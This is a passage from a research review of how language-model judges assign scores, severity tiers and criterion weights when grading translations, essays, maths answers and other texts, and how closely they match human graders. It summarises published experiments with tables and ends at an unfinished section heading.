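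Li, Dou and colleagues recommend trying unusual formats, such as descending order or letter grades. The gains they report are small and vary by judge and benchmark, so a format that helps one judge may well hurt another.

Some of the scores would probably have changed even with the same prompt. The researchers had set the models' temperature to 0, which is meant to remove randomness, but models don't always repeat their scores even at that setting. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, took this into account when they tested what happens if 1 means excellent and 5 means very poor. Each judge graded the texts twice on the normal scale and once on the reversed one, and the researchers then converted the reversed scores back. These are the results for four of the seven judges on SummEval:

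| Judge | Same score when repeated | Same score on the reversed scale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90.1% | 65.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 80.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% |

Gemma almost always repeats its own scores, so reversing the scale must have caused most of its changes, while GPT-5.4 would have changed many of its scores anyway. The last column doesn't account for this difference, so it makes the two models look almost equally robust. Across five benchmarks, reversing the scale lowered agreement by more than two percentage points beyond ordinary variation in 30 of 35 cases.

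This matters for severity ratings because numbered severity scales usually run in the reversed direction, with higher numbers for worse errors. Kim and colleagues did not test such scales. On SummEval, six of the seven judges were least affected when checking whether the source text supported the summary, and most affected when rating the summary's coherence or relevance. The researchers suggest that judges are steadier when they can check a text against something. If so, judges should rate a wrong ticket price more consistently than an awkward sentence. But this explanation doesn't fit all the results, since safety was among the most affected qualities on another benchmark even though its criteria were fairly explicit.

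Averaging a normal and a reversed score raised the correlation with human scores in 13 of 14 cases. Much of this gain may come from grading twice. The mixed average was not clearly better than both the average of two normal scores and the average of two reversed scores in any of 20 cases.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) likewise reports that judges favour certain positions in the list of levels, and that these positions differ between models. The order in which a prompt lists several criteria also had an effect. The paper proposes grading each text several times and rotating the levels so that each score appears equally often in each position.

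### Descriptions, context and complexity

Writing a good description for every level may not always be worth the time. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), correlation with human scores was highest when the prompt described only levels 1 and 5. Descriptions of the three levels in between added little.

Huynh and colleagues tested larger changes to the instructions. They used student essays from three writing tasks, with human scores for separate criteria such as organisation and word choice. Only the instructions for the two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, changed. In the first version, the judge scored all criteria in one request. In the second, it scored each in a separate request. The third also used separate requests but added context and three graded essays, one good, one average and one poor. The table shows the published Kendall correlations, averaged over the criteria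 for each task.

| Writing task | Judge | One request | Separate requests | Separate, with context and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | GPT-4o | .439 | .449 | .535 |
| Argument | Llama | .520 | .539 | .520 |
| First text-based task | GPT-4o | .655 | .658 | .675 |
| First text-based task | Llama | .643 | .671 | .668 |
| Second text-based task | GPT-4o | .582 | .575 | .620 |
| Second text-based task | Llama | .573 | .613 | .625 |

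GPT-4o gained mainly from the context and examples, and Llama mainly from the separate requests. On the argument essays, the additions made Llama's agreement significantly worse on three of the five criteria. Because the researchers added context and examples together, the results don't show which of the two helped GPT-4o.

More graded examples did not always improve GPT-4o's scoring. The original instructions for giving a single overall score contained between 10 and 18 graded essays. Cutting these to three lowered GPT-4o's correlation from .437 to .387 on the argument essays but raised it from .629 to .644 on the second text-based task. The examples for the argument essays came with explanations of their scores, unlike those for the second text-based task, so the explanations may have been more useful than the scores.

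The second part of the study concerned how well chatbots follow instructions. Three experts had scored 250 responses from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about each requirement. Three graded examples raised the correlation for the overall score from .536 to .585 for GPT-4o and from .470 to .578 for Llama, but neither increase was statistically significant.

The yes-or-no questions had a much larger effect. When GPT-4o answered all the questions about a response in one request, its correlation with the experts was .167. This rose to .464 when each question had its own request. Llama's figures were almost the same, .166 and .445. In a single request, the judges strongly favored "yes".

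Huynh and colleagues also conclude that complex rubrics and conservative ways of combining criteria tend to lower agreement, but the evidence for this is weaker. On the argument essays, which had the most complicated rubric for an overall score, GPT-4o agreed better with people on most single criteria than on the overall score. On the other two tasks, agreement was usually higher on the overall score. This difference may have other causes, because the three writing tasks differ in many ways besides the complexity of their rubrics.

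To compare criterion scores with overall scores, the researchers counted one essay as better than another only if it scored at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. Under this rule, a disagreement on one criterion can change the verdict on a pair of essays. They did not apply a less strict rule to the same scores, so the size of this effect is unknown. For the instruction-following responses, they suggest that weighting every requirement equally may explain the low correlations. Equal weighting can't be the main reason for the correlation of .167, because the correlation reached .464 with the same weights when the judge answered each question separately.

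### Clearer to judges, but not closer to people

If several judges disagree about a criterion, its wording may be unclear, so a developer could use disagreement to find and fix unclear wording without paying for human grades. Han and Kim (2026) tested this idea in *Agreement Without Alignment*, fixing their hypotheses and statistical tests before the evaluation. Five judges, three of them Claude models, first graded a small sample of texts. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the clauses they had disagreed on most and added examples where the sample contained suitable ones. For comparison, it also rewrote an equal number of clauses chosen at random from the rest of the rubric.

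On SummEval, rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement between the judges from a Krippendorff's alpha of .577 to .646. Rewriting the random clauses had almost no effect, so disagreement did help to find wording that the judges read differently. But the judges' Kendall correlation with expert scores changed by −.007 (95% interval −.037 to .021). On HealthBench and on USR, a set of chat dialogues, neither agreement between judges nor agreement with experts improved enough to meet the researchers' criteria.

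Agreement with people was slightly higher after the random edits than after the targeted ones on all three benchmarks, although each difference could be due to chance. A likely reason the targeted edits didn't improve agreement is that an editor without human grades doesn't know how the human graders read an unclear clause. If a museum's rubric calls for a major deduction when an answer "misleads the visitor", a rewrite might limit this to wrong facts. All the judges would then agree that "enter freely" is minor, even if the museum's graders consider it misleading. Han and Kim suggest using the judges' disagreement to find unclear clauses and a small set of human grades to decide what they should mean.

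Only 15% of the HealthBench items in the study involved a rewritten criterion, so any effect there would have been hard to detect. The editor also belongs to the same model family as three of the judges, which may have favoured wording that those judges interpret similarly.

Judges can record the wrong verdict on penalty criteria, as happened in one case from the preparations. A HealthBench criterion tells the judge to fail a response that asks the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response did this and should fail, but then wrongly recorded the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna gave the same verdict without an explanation. The human graders in *MA-Bench* had similar trouble with penalty criteria.

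### Graded examples as anchors

Prompts can also include human-graded answers as worked examples, which brought the judge's scores closer to those of human graders in several studies of student work. *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders* (2025) combined three sets of student answers and found that graded examples significantly reduced errors, even when chosen at random. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) reports a comparison of two, four, six, eight and ten examples, half positive and half negative, for grading answers to biology questions. Ten worked best, both on average and for answers of medium quality, which are often the hardest to grade.

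The example grades can also come from a language model. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), a language model graded two example answers for each question in a computer-science exam. With these in the prompt, the average error of Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model, fell from 4.50 to 3.34 points. For Gemini Flash-Lite, it fell only from 3.34 to 3.03. Examples like these pass on the standards of the model that graded them, including any mistakes.

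Examples may also correct a judge's harshness. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges in a bioinformatics course graded too strictly with only the rubric and too generously with only graded examples. Using both gave the best results.

The choice of examples matters because a judge can copy their scores. Li, Dou and colleagues began their study after noticing that a single example of a 4-point answer had changed the scores of unrelated answers. In their experiments, reference answers with scores from 1 to 4 moved several judges' scores towards the reference answer's score. A reference answer with the full 5 points didn't have this effect, and it gave some of the highest correlations with human scores.

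*Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem when the prompt contains several examples. When these were graded essays similar to the one being marked, very good or very bad examples skewed the score towards the most recent ones. A fixed set of one perfect, one average and one failed essay gave steadier results, so a small set that covers the whole scale seems safer than examples chosen separately for each text.

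### Applying the results to severity tiers

The results on score ranges apply to a deduction scheme only when the judge chooses the deductions or the final score itself, as GPT-4 did with the Java programs. If the judge only labels errors and a program subtracts the points, the judge never uses the numerical scale, so the range can't affect its labels.

The results on order and labels are more relevant, because minor, major and critical also form a list of levels with descriptions. A developer can check for such effects with little work by having the judge label the same errors twice with the same prompt and once with the tiers in a different order. Even small shifts in labelling could change scores considerably, because they can happen for every error in a text. In the museum scheme, a change of one tier moves a criterion's score by 20 or 25 points out of 100. A change of one level on a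 1–5 scale moves the score by a quarter of the range, but only once per text.

The middle severity tier may still need a description, despite the results on levels 1 and 5. A judge can place an average answer between the two extremes of a quality scale, but applying "major", the middle of three severity tiers, requires a definition of exactly where that tier begins.

Graded examples would also need to show a single error and its tier, whereas an example in the grading studies is usually a whole answer with its score. A prompt with only examples of critical errors might lead the judge to label more errors as critical, but none of these experiments tested that. Nor did any of them change the number of tiers or the definition of a major error and then compare the resulting deductions with those of human graders.

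## Experiments on how judges assign severity

When a judge scores the museum reply too high, it may have missed the wrong ticket price or marked it as minor, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. To find out, researchers either compare the errors the judge marked with those a person marked, one by one, or show the judge an error it can hardly miss and look only at the penalty.

### Found, but rated too low

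The most detailed comparison of marked errors comes from translation. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) collected annotations of 600 English–Russian translations, two of each of 300 source texts. Three professional linguists independently marked the errors in every translation and rated each error from 1 (negligible or arguable) to 5 (critical). Levels 2 and 3 correspond to minor errors in MQM, and levels 4 and 5 to major ones. Level 1 has no MQM equivalent, so errors at that level carry no penalty.

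Two of the three experts served as references. The researchers compared the third expert with each reference and averaged the results, then did the same for every judge. All the judges in the table below used the same short prompt with two worked examples, a set-up called ORBIT-SC.

The study measures recall of major errors in two ways. The first figure is the share of a reference expert's major errors that the grader marked at any severity. A mark counts if it overlaps with the expert's by at least one character. The second figure includes only marks that the grader rated 3 or higher, which allows a tolerance of one level. The difference between the two figures is the share of major errors that the grader found but rated 1 or 2. The last column gives these errors as a share of the major errors found.

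| Grader | Major errors found | Found and rated at least 3 | Share of found errors rated 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 65.3% | 54.0% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.7% | 61.3% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.2% | 56.8% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.8% | 56.8% | 16% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.7% | 53.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.8% | 45.4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.7% | 53.4% | 12% |

GPT-5.4 found more of the experts' major errors than another expert did, and it underrated the severity of those it found about as often as that expert did. GPT-4.1 found almost as many as GPT-5.4 but underrated more than a quarter of them, so a judge can be good at finding errors and still rate their severity poorly.

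DeepSeek-V3.2 is the worst judge in the table, even though it has the best figure in the last column. It marked 6.12 major errors per translation, while the third expert marked 1.01. Its figure in the last column is good because a judge that calls so many errors major will seldom rate a truly major error too low.

Popov and colleagues interpret the gap as evidence that both people and models tend to under-rate major errors. For the experts, it may just reflect disagreement. The measure starts from errors that one expert rated 4 or 5. A second grader who is equally strict overall, but disagrees about individual errors, will rate some of these lower and other errors higher. The third expert marked nearly as many major errors per translation as the two reference experts (1.13 and 1.11), which doesn't look like leniency. GPT-5.4 marked 1.55, so it isn't lenient overall either. Claude Opus 4.6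 marked only 0.77, so it probably is lenient.

### What the low ratings cost

With the usual MQM weights of 5 for a major error and 1 for a minor one, a judge should deduct 500 points for every 100 major errors. GPT-5.4 misses 25.3 of those errors, so it deducts 126.5 points too few. It rates the severity of another 13.4 as 1 or 2 and deducts at most one point for each instead of five, which adds at least 53.6 points to the shortfall.

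| Points lost per 100 major errors | Missed | Rated 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 173.5 | at least 45.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 126.5 | at least 53.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 139 | at least 61.6 |

The actual loss from low ratings is higher, because a major error rated 3 passes the second test but still converts to a minor error, which deducts one point instead of five. The study doesn't report how many errors received exactly a 3. If a quarter of the 61.3 errors that GPT-5.4 rated 3 or higher did, the judge would miss another 61 points of deductions, and low ratings would account for nearly as many lost points as missed errors.

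If a judge assigns too many major labels elsewhere, its average deduction may not show these losses. Based on the published error counts, the third expert deducts an average of about 9.3 points per translation and GPT-4.1 about 9.4. But GPT-4.1 ranked two translations of the same text in the same order as the reference expert in only 61.0% of cases, compared with 75.3% for the third expert. GPT-5.4 deducts an average of about 11.8 points per translation and DeepSeek-V3.2 about 36.

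In a smaller experiment, experts annotated 600 other translations, then revised their annotations after reading an error list from a judge that combined three models. They marked 7.04 errors per translation after revision, up from 5.60, but major errors rose only from 1.00 to 1.11. The list evidently helped them find many errors they had missed, few of which they considered serious.

### Definitions and examples as anchors

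Popov and colleagues also tested how much explanation a judge needs. The brief prompt contained a short task description, the severity scale and the output format. A longer prompt added full definitions of the error categories and anchors for the severity levels. A third version added short examples of errors to the definitions. The prompt in the last row of the table combines the brief prompt with two fully annotated translations.

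| Major errors found | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief prompt | 46.3% | 54.4% | 45.1% |
| Full definitions | 42.2% | 52.2% | 42.6% |
| Full definitions with short examples | 52.9% | 54.4% | 43.4% |
| Brief prompt with two annotated translations | 64.8% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

Full definitions on their own did slightly worse than the brief prompt with all three models. Adding short examples more than made up for this with GPT-5.2 but made little difference with the other two. The two annotated translations helped every model far more than any change to the definitions.

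When the prompt included the two annotated translations, the length of the instructions made little difference. GPT-5.2 found between 63.4% and 64.8% of the major errors with all three versions, but only 49.5% with the GEMBA-MQM prompt and the same translations.

The examples that helped came from a separate pool that several linguists had annotated together until they agreed. The researchers chose two that together covered about 85% of the error categories and severity levels. Using three or four examples, with wider coverage, did no better. When the researchers instead took examples from WMT's public annotations, GPT-5.2's F1 score for error spans fell to 37.0%, from 39.3% without any examples. With examples annotated by a single expert, the score was 38.8%, about the same as without examples.

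The examples also worked for other language pairs. On Chinese–English translations, the judge found 69.0% of major errors with the two English–Russian examples and 67.1% with two Chinese–English ones. For English–German, the figures were 58.3% and 53.8%. Careful annotation seems to have mattered more than matching the language pair.

Most of these results concern finding errors. The stricter recall figure, which requires a rating of at least 3, is available only for the final set-up, so the tests can't show whether the anchors improved the ratings. The share of the judges' major labels that matched the experts' annotations offers a partial clue. With the two translations added to the brief prompt, this share rose from 58.6% to about 67% for GPT-5.2, but fell from 72.4% to 68.3% for Claude and from 73.5% to 66.8% for Gemini. Anchors that help a judge notice more errors may therefore also lead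 it to assign major labels more readily.

### The same error, a different penalty

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, removed the difficulty of finding the error almost completely. They took Chinese descriptions of photographs and changed a single character, so that a man in a yellow top on a tennis court became a woman or a boy, or wore a purple top or a yellow coat. Twenty-five university students and four models rated the quality of each faulty description from 0 to 100. In half the trials they saw the correct description next to it, and in the other half the photograph. (The two DeepSeek models can't process images, so they saw only text.)

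These are the estimated average scores when the correct description was visible:

| Error | People | GPT-4o | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong gender | 26 | 70 | 44 |
| Wrong colour of clothing | 38 | 79 | 62 |
| Wrong age | 51 | 78 | 66 |
| Wrong type of clothing | 59 | 87 | 70 |

People and models all treated a wrong gender as the worst error and a wrong type of clothing as the mildest. But people scored a wrong colour 12 points lower than a wrong age, while GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored it 1 to 4 points higher. Those 1 to 4 point differences are small enough to be chance, so the safest reading is that these three models treated the two errors as equally bad.

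Doubao, a model from ByteDance, was the only one to rank the error types in the same order as people did, but with smaller gaps. The worst and mildest errors were 34 points apart for people, 25 for Doubao and 17 for GPT-4o. Sun and colleagues warn that Doubao can't separate the error types clearly, since many of its differences were not statistically significant. This is partly because each description received 25 human ratings but only three from each model, so the models' averages are less certain.

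In the two cases where the study could test this, all the models' penalties also depended on what they compared the description with. When GPT-4o saw the photograph instead of the correct text, its scores fell by 28 to 34 points for every type of error. People's scores for gender and age hardly changed, and those for colour and clothing type fell by about 6 points. A tier threshold that suits GPT-4o with a written reference could therefore be quite wrong with an image.

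Sun and colleagues suggest that models have learned the social norms that make gender errors serious but lack human colour perception, though the experiment did not test this explanation. The human order can also vary between studies. In an earlier study they cite, which had a similar design, online workers considered colour errors the worst and age errors the mildest. Sun and colleagues' main experiment used only eight photographs, so a different selection could also have changed the order.

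### Points for work built on a mistake

In mathematics, the number of points deducted for an error depends on how the grader treats the steps that follow it. For one student's algebra slip, the judge deducted 3 points and the expert deducted 12. The judge's written reasoning, which Mao and colleagues reproduce, shows that it applied a common convention called error carried forward, under which a student loses points for a mistake once and can still earn points for later steps that follow correctly from the wrong result. The expert thought the slip invalidated the rest of the solution. Real teachers take both positions, and this rubric evidently required the stricter one.

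The other answer that got too many points even though the judge named its flaws received 10 instead of 5. The student had to prove that a sequence was geometric but checked only the first few terms. The judge noticed this and deducted one point out of seven. It also noticed that the student had left out the first term of a sum, and deducted three out of seven. This answer had no carried errors, so the judge wasn't following a different convention for them. It treated a missing proof as a small omission.

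Mao and colleagues tried several changes to the prompt. They measured how often Gemini 3 Pro's score differed from the expert's by two points or more:

| Prompt | Differences of two points or more |
|---|---|
| Original | 28.7% |
| Continue unclear reasoning in the student's direction before scoring | 33.9% |
| Add a verification step | 34.8% |
| Let several agents vote | 31.2% |

None of these changes helped. They affect how the judge works through an answer, while the disagreement in cases like the algebra slip is about how many points to deduct for a mistake. Even with two graded answers to the same problem as examples, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen 3.5 Plus still matched the expert's score on fewer than 40% of answers. Two examples had helped a great deal in the translation study, but mainly by helping judges find errors. In these two mathematics cases, the judge had already found the errors.

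The source of the errors also affects how closely judges match experts. The researchers had language models write another 224 solutions to the same problems in the style of students, and experts graded these in the same way. Gemini 3 Pro was off by two points or more on 12.8% of them, compared with 28.7% of the real students' answers. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 26.9% and 41.1%. These figures cover all disagreements, not only those about severity, but they are a reason to distrust a judge tested only on artificial mistakes. The image descriptions of Sun and colleagues contained only artificial mistakes, so their results may not carry over to errors writers make naturally.

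### Deductions from correct work

Judges also make the opposite mistake and deduct points where there is no error. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, had GPT-4.1-mini transcribe and grade calculus quizzes at the University of California, Irvine. The judge's scores on 3,945 answers averaged 0.40 points lower than the teaching assistants' scores, and were lower on nine of the ten quizzes. Questions in the paper's examples are worth between 3 and 6 points.

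One student started an integral with an unhelpful choice of terms, left the attempt on the page, then started again and solved the problem correctly. The judge recognised the correct solution but deducted one of three points for the abandoned attempt. It gave full marks after the researchers added a sentence to the prompt instructing it not to penalise false starts that the student later corrects. That sentence was enough in this case because it specified exactly what not to deduct points for.

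Another student found the sum of a series correctly but used odd notation along the way. Using a rubric with fixed points for each step, the judge gave 2 out of 3. With a more flexible rubric that rewarded coherent reasoning, it gave 3, matching the teaching assistant's score. Yu and colleagues therefore graded with both rubrics and kept the higher score, which came closest to the teaching assistants' scores on the quizzes they tested. However, keeping the higher score can only raise grades, so it would help any judge that is too strict, whether or not the second rubric is a better measure.

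Some of the unjustified deductions are unrelated to severity. Reviewers rated 12% of the transcriptions as problematic, and a misread final answer makes correct work look wrong. The teaching assistants were also sometimes lenient, which widens the gap between their scores and the judge's even when the judge's grading is correct.

The reviewers checked 3,851 of the judge's evaluations and found 80% fully correct, 10% acceptable and 11% incorrect. Besides transcription errors, they noticed that the judge penalised valid methods the rubric didn't list and was too generous to answers that followed the expected steps but contained wrong reasoning. In both cases, it seems to have given too much weight to how closely an answer resembled the rubric. Its generosity towards wrong reasoning is close to what happened in the high-school exams, so the two studies conflict less than their average scores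 suggest.

*ERRORQUAKE* documents similar false alarms in short factual answers. An expert examined 340 answers that judges had rated 2.0, a moderate error, and found that 114 (33.5%) deserved a 0 or a 0.5. Typical examples were a correct answer surrounded by caveats, a number rounded differently from the reference, and "emperor" where the reference had "king" for a ruler who used both titles. Human raters made the same kind of mistake at this level in 13.7% of cases.

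A study of translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, makes it possible to compare the cost of false alarms with that of wrong severity labels. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), the author and a panel of language models each labelled 500 items as valid, minor error or major error. The published totals and rates determine the whole table:

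| Author's label | Panel: valid | Panel: minor | Panel: major | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 208 | 96 | 6 | 310 |
| Minor | 4 | 69 | 26 | 99 |
| Major | 1 | 5 | 85 | 91 |

The panel rated 85 of the 91 major errors as major, rated five as minor, and missed one. With weights of 5 and 1, the author's labels add up to 554 points and the panel's to 755, which is 36% more. False alarms on valid items add 126 points to the difference, and minor errors that the panel called major add 104. Errors that the panel missed or rated too low reduce the difference by 29.

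This panel was too harsh, while the judges in the English–Russian study often rated major errors too low, but the two results don't conflict. In the Pali data, the panel also rated six major errors too low, but it made far more mistakes in the other direction. Recall for major errors doesn't show how often judges rate lesser errors too severely. The Pali study relies on a single human grader, and its author notes that the boundaries between the labels are partly a matter of judgement.

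### How many tiers can a judge tell apart?

More severity tiers allow finer distinctions, but only if graders can apply them consistently. *ERRORQUAKE* uses nine levels, from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5. In a pilot with 100 answers, an expert rater reliably distinguished six of the nine. The rater used 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 less often than the whole-number levels, and the judges used them even less.

Six may still be too high for the serious end of the scale. The pilot's published accuracy rates imply that the expert rated only two of the 100 answers 2.5 or higher, which is too few to show whether people can tell 2.5, 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0 apart. The paper says the judges caught every severe error because the 11 answers they rated 2.5 or higher included the expert's two.

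In the full study, pairs of judges reached a quadratically weighted kappa of .374 on the nine levels. Three human experts who rated 519 answers reached .65 to .66. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers selected the 519 answers to cover the whole range of severity, and a wider range raises this kind of statistic.

One result appears to support the nine-level scale. *ERRORQUAKE* ranks models by how quickly their errors become rarer as severity increases. When the researchers merged the nine levels into seven, the new ranking correlated with the original at only .43. When they merged them into five, the correlation was .16. They conclude that users need the full scale.

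But a ranking can depend on fine distinctions that are unreliable. This ranking comes from a fitted curve that is also sensitive to other choices. Under the default method, larger models had relatively more of the most severe errors, but the relationship reversed when the researchers fitted the curve from a fixed level of 1.5 upwards. The final scores are also usually averages of two judges' scores, so some of the 2.5s may come from one judge choosing 2 and the other choosing 3.

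The Pali data allow a more direct test, since one can merge the labels and recalculate the agreement:

| Labels | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, minor, major | 72.4% | .56 |
| Valid, any error | 78.6% | .59 |
| Major, anything else | 92.4% | .77 |

The panel was much better at separating major errors from everything else than at separating errors from valid translations. Most of its disagreements with the author were about whether something was a minor error or no error.

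Each confusion between valid and minor also changes the score least. With five points deducted for a major error and one for a minor error, the 100 confusions between valid and minor shift the deductions by one point each, or 100 points in all. The 31 confusions between minor and major shift them by four points each, or 124 in all. A critical tier worth 25 points, as in GEMBA-MQM, would mean that each confusion between major and critical shifts the deductions by 20 points. Seven of these would add up to 140 points, more than all 31 confusions between minor and major.

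## Experiments on weights and on combining criteria

A judge can find and correctly label every error but still rank texts differently from people if the formula gives one criterion too much influence. To measure this effect, researchers keep the texts and the judge fixed and vary how the formula combines the results.

### A 60–20–20 scheme for long translations

*DiscoX* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) combines severity tiers, unequally weighted criteria and a rule against double-counting in one scheme. Its benchmark contains 200 specialist texts for translation between Chinese and English, including academic papers, news and literature. The texts average about 1,700 tokens, far longer than those in most translation tests.

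The grading system, Metric-S, sends several separate requests to its judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first checks whether the output is a translation at all, and a summary, for example, gets 0. Others look for errors of accuracy, fluency and appropriateness (style, tone and cultural references), and check terms that experts listed in advance for each text. A last request removes duplicate errors. The score is then:

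score = (60 − accuracy deductions) + (20 − fluency deductions) + (20 − appropriateness deductions)

The deduction is 2 points for a minor error, 5 for a major one, 10 for a critical one and 50 for an extremely critical one. Every fluency error counts as minor and every appropriateness error as major. Only accuracy errors can fall in the two highest tiers, so the 50-point deduction never applies to a criterion worth 20 points. Accuracy is worth 60 points, and a 50-point deduction leaves 10 of them.

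In one of the paper's examples, the translator of a text on Machiavelli left out the question "Does Machiavelli hold up Borgia as the model prince?" The judge recorded the omission under all three criteria, as missing content, a break in the argument and a change of style. It also found two unrelated errors.

| Error | Criterion | Deduction at first | Deduction after removing duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
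| Omitted question | accuracy | 5 | 5 |
| Omitted question | fluency | 2 | – |
| Omitted question | appropriateness | 5 | – |
| Another error | fluency | 2 | 2 |
| Another error | appropriateness | 5 | 5 |
| Total | | 19 | 12 |

The score rises from 81 to 88. Without the last step, this one omission would cost 12 points, more than a critical error.

The highest tier covers large omissions, but also any ordinary word left in the source language, even if its translation follows in brackets. A mistranslated word is normally only a major error. One everyday word left untranslated in the museum's notice would lose the translation as many points as ten wrong prices. Freitag and colleagues counted untranslated phrases as ordinary accuracy errors, so the two schemes could give the same text very different scores.

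The criterion weights also work differently from those in the museum example. The formula subtracts deductions from the total without multiplying them by a weight, so a fluency error lowers the total by 2 points whatever share fluency has. The 20 points for fluency only limit how much a translation can lose for fluency errors, and only if the criterion's score can't fall below zero. The published formula has no such floor, although one example has an accuracy score of exactly 0. Without a floor, the split into 60, 20 and 20 would not affect the total, which would be 100 minus all the deductions.

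### What happened with equal weights

Experts scored translations of 50 of the texts. The researchers counted how often Metric-S ranked two systems, or two translations of the same text, in the same order as the experts did. They repeated the count with parts of the scheme removed or changed.

| Version | Systems | Single texts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Metric-S | 85.0% | 55.6% | 70.3% |
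| Duplicates not removed | 80.0% | 52.0% | 66.0% |
| Accuracy only | 70.0% | 55.0% | 62.5% |
| One request with a detailed prompt | 60.0% | 51.8% | 55.9% |
| Equal criterion weights | 50.0% | 46.4% | 48.2% |
| One request with a simple prompt | 20.0% | 29.8% | 24.9% |

The figures for systems rest on very few comparisons. For each translation direction, they are all multiples of 10%, as they would be with five systems, which form ten pairs. If so, removing duplicates corrected the order of only one pair out of 20, while equal weights got seven fewer pairs right than the full version. For single texts, there would be 500 comparisons. Removing duplicates got 18 more of these right and equal weights got 46 fewer right, but the full version beat accuracy alone by only three.

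Equal weights therefore hurt Metric-S more than any other change that kept the separate requests, leaving it no better than chance at ordering systems. This result depends on how the researchers equalized the weights, which the paper doesn't explain. If they rescaled each criterion to a third of the total, the deduction for a mistranslated word would fall from 5 points to 2.8, and that for a fluency error would rise from 2 to 3.3.

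Rescaling the criteria to equal thirds would make fluency the most influential criterion. Across the 20 systems on the benchmark's leaderboard, the standard deviation would fall from 8.7 to 4.8 points for accuracy and rise from 4.0 to 6.6 for fluency. The weights matter more because these two criteria are almost uncorrelated across the systems (about .01).

The effect is clearest for Claude 4, which was one of the most accurate systems but averaged at least seven fluency errors per text. The table compares the experts' scores for four systems on the sample with scores calculated from the leaderboard.

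| System | Experts | 60–20–20 | Equal thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.4 | 71.3 | 66.9 |
| Claude 4 | 57.5 | 54.0 | 46.3 |
| o3 | 51.7 | 55.6 | 60.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.3 | 46.1 | 54.8 |

Experts ranked Claude 4 second. It came a close third under the original weights and last when each criterion had a weight of one third. The leaderboard covers all 200 texts, but the experts graded only a sample, so the leaderboard and expert results are not strictly comparable.

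The experiment is reasonable evidence that accuracy should outweigh fluency when this judge grades specialist translations. It doesn't show that 60–20–20 is better than 50–25–25, because the researchers report only one alternative split. They also didn't test criteria with equal spread, which the argument for equal weights recommends.

A metric can rank systems well and still give inaccurate scores. On the sample, Metric-S gave these four systems between 8 and 17 points more than the experts did. Yet when experts checked the judge's output for each criterion, they approved it in 95% to 98% of cases. Approving a list of errors is easier than producing one, and a reviewer may not notice errors missing from the list.

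### The same judgements, different formulas

Changing the weights had much less effect in a study of yes-or-no criteria. Huynh and colleagues had suspected that conservative ways of combining criteria lower agreement, but did not try a less strict rule on the same scores. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test, keeping the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed and changing only the formula for combining the verdicts. They measured how often people preferred the higher-scoring of two answers.

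In the simplest formula, a model rates the importance of each criterion from 1 to 5, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. A second formula arranges the criteria in a hierarchy, combines them within each group and then combines the groups. The researchers tried both formulas with an additional weighting scheme from earlier work.

| Formula | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
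| Importance weights | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| Hierarchy | 72.6% | 71.3% |
| Importance weights, additional scheme | 72.2% | 73.3% |
| Hierarchy, additional scheme | 72.5% | 71.3% |

None of the more elaborate formulas helped consistently, and the largest gain was 0.3 points. The hierarchy was worse than the corresponding simple formula in three of four comparisons and 0.3 points better in the other. Even the simplest version uses importance weights, so the study doesn't show whether they are better than equal weights.

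The results don't necessarily conflict with those of *DiscoX*. Metric-S combines three broad criteria, and the number of errors in each can vary widely. Yes-or-no criteria have only two possible values, which limits how much their spreads can differ. A rubric also usually has more than three of them, so each has less influence on the total. Suppose a rubric has ten equally variable criteria, two at each weight from 1 to 5. If the criteria are uncorrelated, the weighted total correlates at .90 with a plain count of criteria met. If every pair of criteria correlates at .3, the figure rises to .98. *MA-Bench* found almost the same ranking with and without weights, which fits this calculation.

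The two studies also measured agreement with different kinds of judgment. In *DiscoX*, experts scored long translations, where a serious mistranslation and an awkward phrase can easily favor different translations. Qian and colleagues needed only to identify the preferred answer in each pair.

A hierarchy can also do harm earlier, when it determines which criteria the judge checks. Qian and colleagues edited correct answers to violate particular criteria and asked the judge to identify exactly those criteria. The table shows how often the judge succeeded when the violations were spread over several groups of criteria.

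| How the judge used the hierarchy | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 23.9% | 40.6% |
| Checked groups first, then criteria in suspicious groups | 16.4% | 38.5% |
| Saw the group names while checking each criterion | 28.2% | 41.9% |

Checking groups first saves requests, but if the judge wrongly decides that the museum reply has no fluency problems, it will never look for "freely". The group names probably helped because they made clear what each criterion was about. In a control test with mismatched names, accuracy was lower in 11 of 12 comparisons, though some of the differences were tiny.

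### Weights based on the judge's certainty

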